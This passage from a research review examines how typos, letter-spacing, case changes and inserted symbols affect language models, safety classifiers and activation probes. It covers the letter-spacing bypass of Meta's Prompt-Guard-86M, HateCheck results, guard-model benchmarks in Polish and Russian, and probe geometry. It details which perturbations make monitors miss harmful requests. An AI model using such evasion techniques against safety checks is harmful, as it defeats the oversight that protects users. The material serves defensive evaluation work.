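| None | 32.7% (33% right) | 0.5% (none right) | 0.1% (none right) |
| Overall score | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |

Faulty rewriting was no better than none. The 93% for correct rewriting could partly reflect easier problems, since simple texts may be easier to restore. The effect of the instruction to rewrite is better evidence that rewriting itself helps. With the instruction, 158 problems (about 12%) that had been answered wrongly without rewriting were rewritten correctly and then answered correctly. The instruction also raised the score in thinking mode from 57.5% to 72.8%.

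Without being told to, Llama-3.1-70B tried to rewrite the text in only 5% of its answers. The instruction raised its score from 10.0% to 16.2%, and the example raised it to 50.8%, so the model could restore far more text than it normally did. The models could restore less under heavier noise. With three inserted characters, the example raised Qwen3-30B's score only from 2.6% to 8.5%, and Llama's stayed at about 1%.

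It is less clear how the models remove the noise. They might follow an explicit rule, such as skipping every second character, or their attention might pass over the noise tokens as the layers process the text, with no separate cleaning step. Zhuo and colleagues favour the second explanation. A rule would work equally well at any length, but the scores fell as the text got longer. In one problem they traced, the hidden states also moved further from those for clean text as the input grew. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, put most of their weight on the real characters. They also note that the models restored text in whole words rather than letter by letter, but this is weak evidence because models write in whole words anyway.

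### Typing errors and scrambled letters

The latest version of the study adds tests in which Zhuo and colleagues either replaced letters with neighbouring keys and look-alike symbols or shuffled the letters within words. The scores below are the total numbers of correct answers Qwen3-30B gave without thinking.

| Share of words changed | Typos | Shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48.2% | 71.3% |
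| 50% | 29.5% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 12.2% | 48.4% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 38.5% |

Shuffling keeps all the letters of a word, but some of the typos replace a letter with a digit, such as "l" with "1", which can introduce a false number into an arithmetic problem.

These tests also expose a weakness in the sorting of answers, which Qwen3-30B did itself. When typos affected every word, only 3% of the answers with a rewriting it judged correct were right, although the model solves 94% of the problems in clean text. Many of those rewritings must have read well but changed the problem.

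In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added typos to a tenth of the words, either replacing one character with a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. They averaged the scores over four benchmarks, which covered reading, common sense, sentence completion and maths (GSM8K).

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
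| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

Inserting fillers such as "um" lengthened the prompts but hardly changed the scores, so extra length is not the main problem. Scores fell most on arithmetic. Swapping letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 84.5% to 56.9% on GSM8K arithmetic problems, but only from 87.8% to 81.2% on yes/no questions about a passage.

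The exact sizes of these losses should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, Zhu and colleagues found that the failures on GSM8K mostly involve numbers. An error in a number changes the question itself, and no reader can recover the original. Second, their results for the same setting disagree. With neighbouring-key errors, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points on GSM8K in the main experiment but only 5 in a later comparison on 500 problems. With swapped letters, it lost 28 points in the main experiment and 1 in the later comparison.

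Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided the first of these difficulties by leaving numbers and number words alone. They generated errors from the keyboard layouts of twelve languages and tested 18 open models on reading, exam questions, arithmetic, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With a typo rate of 10%, the chat versions lost these shares of their clean scores:

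| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Realistic typos lowered accuracy less than random ones. At a typo rate of 70%, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 38.8% of the arithmetic problems when the errors followed keyboard habits, and 12.0% when they were unrelated to the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen many ordinary human typos in training. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores, but typos still lowered them by about as much. Chat training did not reduce the loss either.

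Averaged over tasks, English was among the most robust languages, with results ranging from a 2.0% gain for Gemma to a 5.6% loss for Qwen. Performance fell by between 5.9% and 17.5% in Bengali, depending on the model family, and by between 4.7% and 15.8% in Russian. Since Russian text is plentiful, Zhao and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the script as well as the amount of training data.

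How well models handle Chinese depends heavily on the type of perturbation. In Zhu and colleagues' study, neighbouring-key errors lowered scores on a set of Chinese arithmetic problems by 30 points, although Chinese had been the more robust language when noise was inserted between characters. Replacing a single Chinese character can remove an entire word, whereas inserted noise leaves all of the original text in place.

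### Spaces inside words

Direct tests of literal letter-spacing are scarce. In the most relevant one, Tong and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved fully letter-spaced school maths problems about as well as clean ones. Qwen3-30B, by contrast, could not cope with inserted asterisks, even though a space after every letter is also an inserted character. The models differ, but spaces may simply be more familiar, since people sometimes space out words for emphasis.

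The closest evidence on stray spaces at random points within words comes from Polish. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) tested three models on five classification tasks, including product reviews, unfair contract terms and cyberbullying, and counted how many of each model's correct labels became wrong. The table shows the results averaged over the five tasks.

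| Model | Spaces inside words | Neighbouring-key errors | Missing accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 27.8% | 33.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.8% | 14.0% | 1.4% |

In all fifteen pairings of model and task, spaces did less damage than keyboard errors. Specialising in a language did not protect Bielik, a model built for Polish. These rates are higher than accidental errors would produce, because Chrabąszcz and colleagues used a smaller model to find the words that mattered most to each label and changed only those.

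Spacing can also lower a score without affecting comprehension. In Yao, Chen and colleagues' *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), irregular spaces around cues such as "Answer:" reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score on common-sense questions from 62.1% to 34.3%, and a small Gemma model's from 43.0% to zero. The test accepted only answers in the exact format expected. When the researchers told the models which answers were possible and restricted the output to them, Llama's score recovered to 56.1% and Gemma's to over 40%. The models had mostly understood the questions but answered in the wrong format.

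### Changes of case

Writing everything in lower case barely affects performance. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting short requests by what the user wants. Among the 28 models with reasonable scores on unaltered text, lower case caused no measurable loss, missing punctuation caused a negligible loss, and typos caused the largest. Dillitzer and colleagues found little change in accuracy when they put whole prompts in capitals, lower case or title case.

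Mixed case lowers scores more. When Dillitzer and colleagues put only the correct answer in alternating capitals, Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 2.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B up to 14.0. When the correct answer was in lower case and everything else alternated, Qwen lost 6.8 points on a set of hard exam questions. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, mostly stayed within half a point of their normal scores regardless of letter case.

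Putting the correct answer in full capitals raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on those exam questions from 29.6% to 44.4%. The capitals marked the right option, so this gain is not evidence that capitals aid comprehension. The answer also stood out in the tests with alternating case, so mixed case may reduce accuracy more than those tests measured. None of these studies randomly capitalised an entire prompt, including the answer, as a reader would expect in a test of case.

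### Compressed models

People often save memory by quantizing a model, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 perturbations, including typos, case changes and look-alike symbols, to trivia questions. The accuracy of the 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B stayed close to the original's. For a given amount of memory, 4-bit models were also the most accurate on perturbed questions, because quantization leaves room for a larger model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 in 4 bits takes about as much memory as an 8-billion-parameter one in 16 bits.

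Stronger compression works less well. At 2 bits, the models' predictions moved far from those of the originals and accuracy was consistently poor. Pruning, which sets a share of the parameters to zero, caused noticeable losses once it removed half the parameters, though the losses were smaller in larger models.

Ayadi and colleagues go further and conclude that quantization makes models more robust. Their evidence is mainly that some 4-bit models were better than the original at being less certain when they were wrong. These models' accuracy on perturbed text was only close to the original's, so the safer conclusion is that 4-bit compression does little harm.

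### Do larger models solve the problem?

At least in Qwen3, increasing model size nearly eliminates the loss from fragmentation alone. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models also withstood inserted noise better than smaller ones of the same family. Size is a poor guide across families, however. With one inserted character, Llama-3.1-70B scored far below the smaller Qwen3-30B.

The claim fails for everyday errors. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Brittlebench* by adding typos, split and merged words, and extra spaces to six multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted only the most damaging of these changes for each model and benchmark, so a typical loss would be smaller.

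| Model | Average worst loss, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 |

The best and worst models differ by less than three points, although the Qwen models alone differ eightfold in size. Within a family, larger models lose a little less, but GPT-5 lost as much as a model with 4 billion parameters. A high score on clean text does not guarantee robustness either. In the intent-classification test, Qwen2-7B had the best clean score of all 41 models, yet typos lowered its score nearly nine times as much as they lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of the same size. Training seems to matter more than size in these tests. Ayadi and colleagues found that on perturbed questions, larger models' uncertainty was a poorer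 guide to which answers were wrong.

Longer reasoning gives conflicting results. It helped against inserted characters, and case changes had almost no effect on reasoning models. But it made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos, increasing the loss caused by neighbouring-key errors from 9.3 to 14.7 points. Damaged numbers could explain why reasoning failed to repair these errors, but not why it increased the loss.

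None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. The newest frontier model they cover is GPT-5.4, which Zhu and colleagues tested only with fillers and light typing errors. The newest models tested with noise after every letter are DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3, both from 2025. The mixed-case tests cover only open models with up to 20 billion parameters.

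## Why do safety classifiers miss text that chat models can still read?

A safety classifier is often much smaller than the chat model it protects, so it can fail to recognize reformatted words that the chat model still recognizes. In 2024, for example, spacing out the letters of malicious prompts cut one classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0.2%, although leading chatbots could still read such text.

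There are three common explanations, which can all be true at once. The classifier may have too little capacity to rebuild words from fragments. If so, larger classifiers should lose less performance on perturbed text. Its training data may have contained no perturbed examples, in which case even a small classifier should handle such text once trained on it. Or the classifier may rely on a few words that signal harm, and fail when a perturbation breaks them up. It should then also make mistakes on clean text, by flagging harmless sentences that contain those words and missing harmful ones that don't.

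### The Prompt-Guard-86M case

Meta released the classifier Prompt-Guard-86M in July 2024 as part of the safety tools for its Llama 3.1 chat models. According to Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the classifier should flag prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection is text from a third party, such as a web page, that gets a model to carry out instructions its user never intended. A jailbreak is an instruction designed to override a model's safety features. The classifier has 86 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary table, while the smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion.

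Robust Intelligence, a security company now part of Cisco, tested Meta's PromptGuard classifier on 450 malicious prompts. SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* reports that 433 were injections and 17 were jailbreaks. According to Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's Llama Classifier*, PromptGuard flagged all 450 in their original form but only one after the researchers spaced out the letters and changed the punctuation, so the drop cannot be attributed to spacing alone. ChatGPT and Claude understood a letter-spaced injection and refused to follow it because their own safety training still worked. The danger was to chat models that relied on the classifier for protection. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*, an automatically generated entry in an incident register, classes the case as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

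The test included no harmless prompts, so it does not show how well the classifier distinguished attacks from ordinary messages. A classifier that flagged every clean text would also have scored 100%. The collapse in detection is still clear, because 449 of the 450 verdicts changed.

The researchers found the weakness by looking at how Meta had made the classifier. Meta had fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a general language model from Microsoft, by training it further for a particular task. For each token, the researchers compared the vector, or row of numbers, in the vocabulary table before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences. The vectors for words such as "poem" and "news" had changed the most, and those for single letters had barely changed. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning had taught the classifier to recognise attacks by their words but not by single letters.

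This is consistent with training data that lacked letter-spaced attacks, because fine-tuning mainly changes the vectors of tokens that occur in the examples. But it is weak evidence about the cause, because the differences were tiny for nearly all tokens, averaging below 0.0003, and the comparison covered only the vocabulary table. Models rebuild words in the layers above that table, so a letter's vector could stay the same while those layers learned to combine letters. A stronger test would repeat the fine-tuning with letter-spaced attacks included and check whether detection returned. Cisco says Meta has since fixed the problem. The successor model, Prompt Guard 2, uses a modified tokenization.

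### HateCheck

Researchers had documented similar failures before chatbots became popular. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short sentences for testing programs that detect hate speech. The team chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Five people labelled each sentence, and the team kept only sentences on which at least four agreed with the intended label.

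The suite has 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones. Each harmless sentence differs as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, changing one word turns a declaration of hatred for a group into a declaration of love. Both sentences name the same group, so a classifier that reacts only to the name will get one of them wrong.

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models fine-tuned on different sets of labelled tweets, with about 25,000 tweets for BERT A and about 100,000 for BERT B. They also tested two commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows the share of hateful sentences each of the four systems caught.

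| Test | Sentences | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred, normal spelling | 140 | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 133 | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Letters missing | 140 | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Spaces between words missing | 141 | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% | 13.5% |
| Spaces between letters | 173 | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
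| Digits in place of letters | 173 | 48.0% | 43.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |

Letter-spacing was the hardest spelling test for both BERT models, although Röttger and colleagues' printed example spaces out only one word of the sentence. Removing the spaces between words hurt their performance less, probably because it keeps the letters of each word together. Perspective did better throughout, but its architecture and training data are not public, so its better results do not support any one explanation over the others. SiftNinja's 22.5% does not show robustness, because it missed 91% of all the hateful sentences in the suite. The tests use different sentences, so its higher score here may have nothing to do with the spacing.

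HateCheck does not test capitalisation. Such a test would have been pointless for the BERT models that Röttger and colleagues used, which were uncased and so converted all text to lower case before splitting it into tokens. These models therefore receive "RuNnInG" and "running" as the same input, and they cannot use capitals to tell "US" from "us".

Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the suite to ten more languages in *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, and it caught between 58.0% (Polish) and 89.7% (Hindi) of letter-spaced sentences. Mandarin had no letter-spacing test. Letter-spacing was the hardest of the five spelling tests in Dutch, Polish and Portuguese, but missing letters were harder in French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish.

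The model's high Hindi score on letter-spaced hate may reflect a tendency to flag too much Hindi text in general, since it also flagged about half of the neutral Hindi sentences that mention a group. Both versions of HateCheck are open to this problem because their spelling tests contain only hateful sentences, so a classifier that treated all odd spelling as hate would get a perfect score on those tests.

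Newer moderation models do fairly well on HateCheck overall. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.85 for SafePhi, a model fine-tuned for the study. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. This overall score is a poor measure of how well a model handles letter-spacing, because fewer than 5% of the sentences use it. Perspective's results are now mainly of historical interest because its operators have announced its closure, which is the subject of *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026).

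### Reliance on telling words

The harmless sentences in HateCheck provide good evidence that classifiers rely on individual words associated with hate speech. The classifiers mostly mislabelled sentences that contained such words but negated or condemned the hateful statement. Perspective caught every direct threat but correctly labelled only 3.8% of harmless sentences that negated a hateful statement, for example by denying that a group deserves harm. The two BERT models got 12.8% and 12.0% of these right. When a harmless sentence quoted hate speech to condemn it, Perspective was right 15.6% of the time and the BERT models 26.6% and 32.9%.

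*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services with over five million queries in 2024 and found that they also often relied on the names of groups to predict hate speech. In one dataset, only half of the 400 sentences about Jewish people were toxic, but Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of them. Perspective missed more toxic comments when telling words were absent. It missed 20.9% in a collection of mostly explicit comments and 75.4% in a collection where the hate was mostly implied.

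Guard models for chatbots show a similar gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that guard models detected 91% of prompts from a public test set with openly harmful wording, but only 24% of new prompts that expressed harmful intent in plausible professional language. The models may have seen some of the public prompts in training, which could explain part of the gap.

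If a classifier depends on a handful of words, breaking only those words can remove most of the classifier's evidence, while a chat model can still use the rest of the sentence. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of these studies tested it directly by damaging the words the classifier depends on in one copy of a text and the same number of other words in another copy, then comparing how often the classifier missed each.

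### Limited capacity

Small classifiers probably struggle with reformatted text. The smallest Qwen3 models lost by far the most performance when Zhuo and colleagues split text into single characters. Several current guard models have 0.6 billion parameters or fewer, and some are built on Qwen3-0.6B. Many classifiers also produce a single label straight after reading the text, without the chance chat models have to write out a clean version first.

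Classifiers can also read only a limited number of tokens at once. Meta's *Prompt Guard* has a window of 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words of ordinary English. If every letter took one token, the window would hold only about 100 words. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one.

A Polish experiment, however, counts against a simple rule that larger is better. For *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 900 prompts and chatbot answers, with 200 safe items and 50 from each of 14 categories of harm. They then made a perturbed copy with between 1 and 20 edits per item. Some edits imitated typing mistakes, missing Polish accents and the errors of software that reads scanned pages. Others inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced characters at random.

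Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe items. Labeling every item unsafe would score 0.438. "All data" means the researchers fine-tuned the model on their own 6,487 Polish examples plus two larger collections translated from English. The GPT models received one example for each category of harm.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, own Polish data only | 0.927 | 0.913 | −0.014 |
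| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | −0.042 |
| HerBERT, all data | 0.935 | 0.879 | −0.056 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, all data | 0.938 | 0.814 | −0.124 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 | −0.057 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.847 | 0.805 | −0.042 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.837 | 0.772 | −0.065 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 | −0.087 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B, all data | 0.929 | 0.748 | −0.181 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 | −0.091 |
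| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.745 | 0.665 | −0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.841 | 0.542 | −0.299 |

HerBERT, a BERT-style model for Polish with a little over 100 million parameters, was more robust than fine-tuned models with 8 billion. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that small specialised models are still useful. HerBERT was trained on Polish text, so its vocabulary and what it learned about Polish spelling may have helped it with damaged Polish words.

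HerBERT may instead have done well on perturbed text because the training and test items came from the same source, and it learned features of that source that typing errors leave intact. The version with the best score on perturbed text fell to 0.678 on a different test set translated into Polish, where Llama-Guard-3-8B with the same training scored 0.794. Adding the translated data to HerBERT's training improved its score on that test set but lowered its score on perturbed text. The result also may not carry over to letter-spacing, because the edits averaged about ten per item, which would leave most words of a long answer untouched.

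In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (September 2026) tested 35 guard models, including their own, on clean and altered Russian requests. The effect of model size is easier to isolate here because the comparison includes several sizes of the same guard model. They altered each of 345 harmful requests in eight ways. Five of these changed the case or inserted or replaced symbols. The other three wrote the Russian in Latin letters, mimicked typing with the wrong keyboard layout, or reworded the request informally.

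| Model (billions of parameters) | Misses, clean | Misses, altered | False alarms, clean | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard (4) | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6) | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8) | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6) | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6) | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
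| OpenGuardrails (15) | 32% | 40% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Within each family, larger models missed fewer altered requests. But altering the text raised the miss rate by about the same amount for all three sizes of Qwen3Guard, seven to nine points, so the larger versions were better at the task in general. For YuFeng-XGuard, the increase was smaller in the larger model, at 11 points compared with 19. Across families, size had very little relation to the miss rate. OpenGuardrails is the largest model here and missed 40% of the altered requests, three times as many as HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

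Capacity therefore matters, but it cannot explain most of the differences between current guard models. It may matter more for harsher perturbations and for classifiers as small as Prompt-Guard-86M. Neither study reports a separate score for letter spacing.

### Training data without perturbed examples

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's low miss rate on altered text suggests that training can make up for small size. Its training data included 38,729 altered examples, both harmful and harmless. The comparison favours the model, though, because its developers wrote the Russian test, consulted it during development and used five of the eight test alterations in training.

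In a development experiment that isolates the effect better, they trained an earlier version of the model with and without examples typed in the wrong keyboard layout, a common accident for people who switch between Russian and English. The model missed 35.7% of harmful requests in the wrong layout when it had trained on those examples and 62.6% when it had not, even though its training included other kinds of altered text. In another early version, the training examples and the test used slightly different letter substitutions for the same accident, and the model missed 67.5%. After the team made the substitutions match and rebalanced the data, it missed 12.5%. Several things changed between those versions, but the result suggests that the model had learned a particular pattern of substitutions rather than a general ability to read damaged text.

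Training on altered text also helps other kinds of detectors, such as the activation probe of David and colleagues. But it does not always make a classifier robust, and the finished HiveTraceGuard-Pro is an example. The table gives its results for each type of change, and the clean row gives its results on the same requests before they were altered.

| Change | Misses | False alarms | In training data |
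|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 4.1% | 5.3% | – |
| Lower case | 4.6% | 3.3% | No |
| Full capitals | 7.0% | 17.3% | No |
| Random capitals | 13.6% | 19.3% | Yes |
| Inserted symbols | 9.9% | 8.4% | Yes |
| Replaced symbols | 12.2% | 12.7% | Yes |
| Latin letters | 8.1% | 13.1% | Yes |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 12.5% | 26.2% | Yes |
| Informal rewording | 30.7% | 10.7% | No |

Random capitals tripled the misses even though the training data contained 6,163 examples of them. Lower case did no noticeable harm even without special training, presumably because so much ordinary text is in lower case. Informal rewording caused more than twice as many misses as any other change, although it leaves the words readable. This could be because the classifier relies on particular wording or because its training data lacked informal rewordings, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

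HateCheck tested two BERT models that differed only in the tweets they were trained on. BERT A caught 17 percentage points more of the sentences with missing word boundaries than the other model did, but only six points more of the letter-spaced sentences. Its lead on hateful sentences overall was ten points. The choice of training tweets made little difference to how well the models detected letter-spaced hate, perhaps because neither collection contained many letter-spaced examples.

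Of the three explanations, a lack of training examples has the most direct support, because removing such examples made a classifier worse. It is well established that classifiers rely on telling words in clean text, but the idea that this makes them fail on perturbed text is an inference. Limited capacity has the weakest support as an explanation for current guard models. Most of the evidence on these models comes from Polish and Russian text, and results in English may differ.

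### Harmless text flagged because it looks odd

A classifier can also make the opposite error and treat odd formatting as a sign of harm. Llama Guard 4 is the clearest example in Oblakov and colleagues' comparison. When they altered the harmful requests, its misses fell from 38% to 16%, but its false alarms rose at the same time from 7% to 24%. The model is unlikely to have understood damaged text better than clean text, and the rise in false alarms suggests that it flagged many requests because they looked strange.

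The size of that rise is uncertain because the clean harmless requests were a larger and easier set than the altered ones. Before any alteration, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of the full set but 5.3% of the 450 requests that the researchers later altered. The fall in misses is not affected, because the researchers used the same harmful requests throughout.

Out of 1,000 harmless requests like those in the test, HiveTraceGuard-Pro would flag about 53 in normal spelling, 173 in full capitals and 193 in random capitals. These requests deal with sensitive subjects such as pharmacology and the history of fascism, so the rates for everyday messages would probably be lower. The model's instructions may be part of the problem. The policy text sent with every request lists using obfuscation to hide a request as an attack in its own right, which could make the model more likely to flag unusual spelling.

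Larger models can also flag harmless text when its formatting is unusual. Oblakov and colleagues considered using a 32-billion-parameter model to label training examples for their own smaller model. On a sample of harmless text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, the large model flagged 82.7% and the small one 25.3%, and they dropped the idea. GPT-4.1's large drop in score on the perturbed Polish set might have a similar cause, but the combined score does not show whether it missed harmful items or flagged safe ones.

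These false alarms affect people whose writing differs from standard spelling because of typing errors, a borrowed keyboard or a dialect. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which surface features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than those of white-aligned English.

Oblakov and colleagues ran six further rounds of training with additional data, but reducing either misses or false alarms on altered text tended to increase the other. In a round aimed at false alarms, the false-alarm rate for text typed in the wrong keyboard layout fell from 26.2% to 22.2%, but misses on altered harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the team did not adopt the result. Every round used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger model with the same training might avoid the trade-off.

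## Why do typos mislead detectors that read a model's internal activations?

A probe reads the chat model's own activations, so unlike a separate safety classifier, it should benefit from that model's ability to recover misspelled words. Even so, a few typos near the end of a message can make a probe miss a harmful request that the chat model still understands. A typo changes the activations sharply, but mostly for the next few tokens, so it most affects a probe that uses only the last token of the message.

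### How a linear probe decides

The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe has one weight for every number in the activation vector. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the message. Training adjusts w and b until harmful messages score high and harmless ones score low.

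Suppose the vector has only two numbers, x = (8, 6), and the probe has w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a threshold of 5. The score is 8, so the probe flags the message. Replacing the 6 with any other number would not change the score, because its weight is zero. In general, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains, the score depends only on the part of x that lies along w, so moving x at right angles to w does not change it.

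There are good reasons to expect misspellings to have little effect on such a probe. Models usually rebuild damaged words in their early layers, and the main probe that David and colleagues tested takes its vector from the last layer. Harmful intent also seems to have a stable direction in a model's activations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports such a direction in 12 models from four families, and 100 labelled examples of each class were enough to find it. If a model infers the same intent from a misspelled request, the vector should reach about as far along that direction as it does for the correctly spelled version.

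### How far a typo moves the activations

David and colleagues tested this expectation by replacing single letters with neighbouring keys in 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words. They compared activations on the clean and perturbed prompts at four depths in each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so the measurement reflects a swapped token rather than a word split into more tokens.

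At the typo's position, the vector rotated by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. This is a large change, since the vectors at the end of two different prompts were only 34.6° apart on average. The rotation was no smaller in the later layers, where one might expect word recovery to have removed it.

A model can recover a misspelled word even when the typo rotates the vector a lot. The vector may contain both the intended word and the fact that it was misspelled. When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama replied that the user probably meant France and named Paris, even though the vector at the end of the misspelled message had rotated by 44.2°.

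The effect fades quickly. In Llama, it fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens and then kept shrinking slowly. The other two models showed much the same pattern, although Qwen had some unexplained bumps in its middle layers. The effect probably fades because each later token starts with its own undamaged vocabulary entry and gathers information from many earlier positions, only one of which is the typo.

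An error near the end of a message therefore affects a probe at the last token more than the same error further back. The table shows how far single errors rotated the vector at the probe's position in Llama.

| Change | Distance from the probe's position | Rotation there |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Question mark typed as a full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
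| Question mark typed as another symbol | 1 token | 26.4° |
| An entirely different prompt | – | 34.6° |

The kind of error matters too, since the last two punctuation errors have different effects even though they are equally close to the probe. A second typo raised the combined effect on later tokens to about 1.6 to 2 times that of one typo.

### How rotation changes the score

When a vector of length R rotates by an angle θ without changing length, its tip moves a straight-line distance, called the chord, of

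2R sin(θ/2)

With R = 10 and θ = 45°, the chord is 2 × 10 × sin 22.5°, or about 7.7. A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of w. Ten tokens away from the typo, the rotation is 4.7° and the chord is only 0.8, so the same typo can change the score far less.

How much the score really changes depends on the direction of the rotation. In the earlier example, x = (8, 6) has length 10 and scores 8. Rotating it by 45° in one direction gives about (1.4, 9.9). The score falls to 1.4, below the threshold of 5, and the probe misses the message. Rotating it by 45° in the other direction gives (9.9, −1.4), which raises the score to 9.9. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, so a vector can also rotate almost entirely at right angles to w and keep nearly the same score. (The probes in these experiments rescale the numbers first, so the formula illustrates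 the geometry and does not give their exact scores.)

This explains why a typo can change the probe's verdict on one message but have little effect on another. In David and colleagues' detection test, the typical harmful message's score barely changed after the errors, but one in twenty messages lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How many harmful messages the probe misses

The detection test used Llama, and most of the typos were near the end of the message. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed 146 of every 1,000 harmful messages instead of 26.

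| Harmless messages flagged, per 1,000 | Harmful messages missed, clean | Harmful messages missed, with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 146 |
| 50 | 5 | 33 |

Moving the threshold does not fix this. The figure of 146 is for a threshold already reset on perturbed text to keep false alarms at 10 per 1,000. Even with 50 false alarms per 1,000, the probe misses 33 harmful messages, compared with 26 in clean text with 10 false alarms per 1,000. Matching the clean-text detection rate would therefore take more than five times as many false alarms.

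Adjusting the threshold can't fully correct the problem because typos don't lower every score by the same amount. They leave most scores unchanged and change a few by a lot. One in twenty harmless messages also scores at least 0.185 higher. Some harmful messages then score below some harmless ones, so no single threshold can classify both correctly.

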